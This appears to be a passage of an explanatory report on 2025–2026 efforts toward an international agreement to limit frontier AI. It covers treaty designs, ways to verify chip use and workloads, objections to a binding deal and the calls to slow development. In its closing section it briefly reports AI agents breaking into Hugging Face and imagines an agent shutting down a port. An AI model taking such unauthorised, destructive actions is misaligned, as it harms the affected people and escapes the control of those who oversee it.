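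Agreed signs would give governments the known threshold that the students lacked. But crossing an agreed line doesn't automatically cause a disaster, so fear alone won't make governments respect it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is the better choice. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments had not made one by early December.

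A limit on training is the most direct design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which countries would accept continuous on-site checks of all chip use at declared facilities. If a technical body decided that its methods could not rule out prohibited work, operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The draft compares this rule to the one for American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without federal inspectors present. Putting the burden of proof on operators would make cheating harder, but a gap in the inspectors' methods could shut down a hospital's AI service.

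In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two of the researchers, describes a pause of perhaps ten years. Since a few companies dominate the chip supply chain, governments would have few factories to monitor, but they would still have to deal with the training chips already in data centres.

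The allied club is the easiest to start, because its members already trust each other to some extent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a version of it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restates a plan in which companies first let in outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry then manage the pace together, and the United States seeks safety coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. A club can set common tests without waiting for China, but its members would be restraining themselves while an outsider might still race. The club also conflicts with the UN-centred system proposed by Zeng and colleagues, who argue that technology controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them.

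Current laws would support only parts of these designs. The EU could enforce rules on access and release, but the United States and China would need new rules before they could keep a promise to limit training.

### How would anyone check?

Inspectors would want to know where the chips are, what they are doing, and whether anyone is hiding more of them.

| Method | How mature it is | Main weakness |
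|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Manufacturers keep sales records, but no international register exists | Chips already sold, smuggling |
| Data-centre inspection | Cameras, seals and site visits are routine in nuclear inspections but untested for an AI treaty | Undeclared sites, and companies' fear of spying |
| Workload checks | Mostly research | Operators can disguise training |
| Whistleblowers | Some national laws protect them, but no AI treaty does | Severe danger to insiders in repressive states |

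Chip accounting would give each advanced chip an identity and require its owner to report every sale or move, much like a register of dangerous materials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because searching for secret data centres looks difficult. Accounting would be most reliable for new chips, since inspectors could start counting at the factory.

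Inspectors could compare a declared data centre with its plans, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that cameras could reveal whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with monitoring equipment. Suppliers' records could also help, since an order for enough cooling equipment for 50,000 chips would be suspicious if the buyer had declared only 5,000.

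Inspectors could use workload checks to find out what chips are doing without reading the developer's code. Power use can help distinguish training from answering users' questions, because the two often put different demands on the hardware. This is getting harder with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the good ones, so much of its training looks like ordinary use. Inspectors could also make large training runs harder by limiting the chips' numerical precision or the speed of the connections between them.

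A whistleblower could reveal things a power meter can't detect, such as an order to run a secret project. An international agreement would need to give whistleblowers safe ways to contact foreign inspectors, and perhaps asylum. An engineer who reported a violation in an authoritarian country would take a much bigger risk than one in San Francisco, so whistleblowing would probably be more likely to expose violations in open societies than in closed ones.

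Better algorithms weaken every method that depends on counting compute. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to achieve the same result. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold. A treaty with a fixed limit would allow more dangerous models every year, and one that kept lowering its limit would cover more and more ordinary computing.

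Developers can also spread training across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblowers and chip records could still work then. But if training spread to thousands of consumer devices, checks on AI chips would be much less useful.

A violator who downloads a strong open-weight model can skip the most visible step, training one from scratch. A training limit could only prevent future releases of stronger open models. This favours an early agreement, since each release before then would put another model outside its control.

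*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that very capable AI might help a country defeat verification. It also lists methods that researchers must start developing early to have them ready when governments need them. Governments can fund that work before they agree on any limit.

### Why many people oppose a binding deal

President Trump's main objection is that the United States could lose its advantage. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and cited the risk that China would catch up. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not get ahead in AI. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it would delay medical and economic benefits, but he still wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep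 pace.

The difference between slowing and stopping depends on the size of the American lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successors. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and China didn't slow down, two to six waits would use up a lead of that size.

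In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the loss to be smaller because slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. That is plausible for laboratories that copy, but Chinese developers also make their own advances.

A country might also cheat. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme after ratifying a treaty that banned it, and an AI project would be easier to hide than many weapons factories. An honest country could restrain itself for years before discovering that its rival had not. This is a good reason to reject a training limit without inspections, but a weaker reason to reject agreements on incident reports or common tests, where a country loses little if the other side cheats.

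Others fear the power that enforcement would create. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would have a kill switch, and that companies with large legal teams end up writing the rules meant for them. The hardware proposal shows why the concern is reasonable. Manufacturers could make inference-only chips that run only approved models, and whoever approved the models would then decide which AI everyone else could use. Published criteria, appeals to a court and exemptions for small developers would reduce the danger, though a government that controlled its courts could ignore them all.

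Rules can also be set too early. A treaty that fixed its limits in 2023 would have missed many of the gains developers have since made through work done after the main training run, and governments amend treaties slowly. The draft treaty addresses this by letting a technical body update the treaty's methods. This makes the rules more flexible but gives unelected officials more discretion, which Le Pogam objects to.

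### The calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues take "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction can build AI above a specified capability level. They suggest starting with American rules and then extending them to other countries.

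Amodei joined the call in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he proposed five elements for an American law:

- risk assessments that also cover training and internal use
- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- evaluators inside companies with access similar to employees'
- the 60- to 90-day wait, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors
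- a power to block training or use when capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the wait. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day. They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and requiring safeguards before each step, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI also asked for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster rivals. This concern was reasonable, since Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

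Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) and asks governments to ban superintelligence now. ControlAI drafted the British bill with the same aim. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The article also cites safety experts who think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. A ban is simpler to state than a limit on the pace of development, but legislators would still have to define superintelligence in a way that a tester could apply before superintelligence exists.

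Governments have mostly responded with talks and voluntary measures, such as the White House Accord and the planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing. According to Al Bayan, Britain's proposed Manchester agreement aims to set internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk. It would not stop AI development either. National leaders called for action at the UN in September. In *Statement*, for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words but said the situation required practical solutions.

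According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, American politics may change a little in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. They could hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump could veto them, and only a president can ratify a treaty.

### Will it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. For example, governments adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster began. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect governments to accept costly measures on AI only after similar "warning shots".

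The summer of 2026 suggests that a warning shot has to be severe to produce a binding agreement. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, governments held briefings, sent questions and signed declarations, but none accepted a binding international limit. A crisis could also divide governments. If an American agent shut down a Chinese port, Beijing might suspect an attack and speed up its own AI programme. In June, Washington responded to its fears about Anthropic's models by cutting off foreigners, including allies.

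Miotti argues that governments should not wait for another warning, because they need to act while they still can. An AI disaster might leave no time to negotiate, or might kill many people before anyone was persuaded to act. Even if a crisis created the political will for an agreement, governments would still need a register of chips, trained inspectors and tested ways to check workloads. Governments that expect to agree only after a disaster therefore have a strong reason to put these in place, and to pass the national laws they depend on, before one happens.
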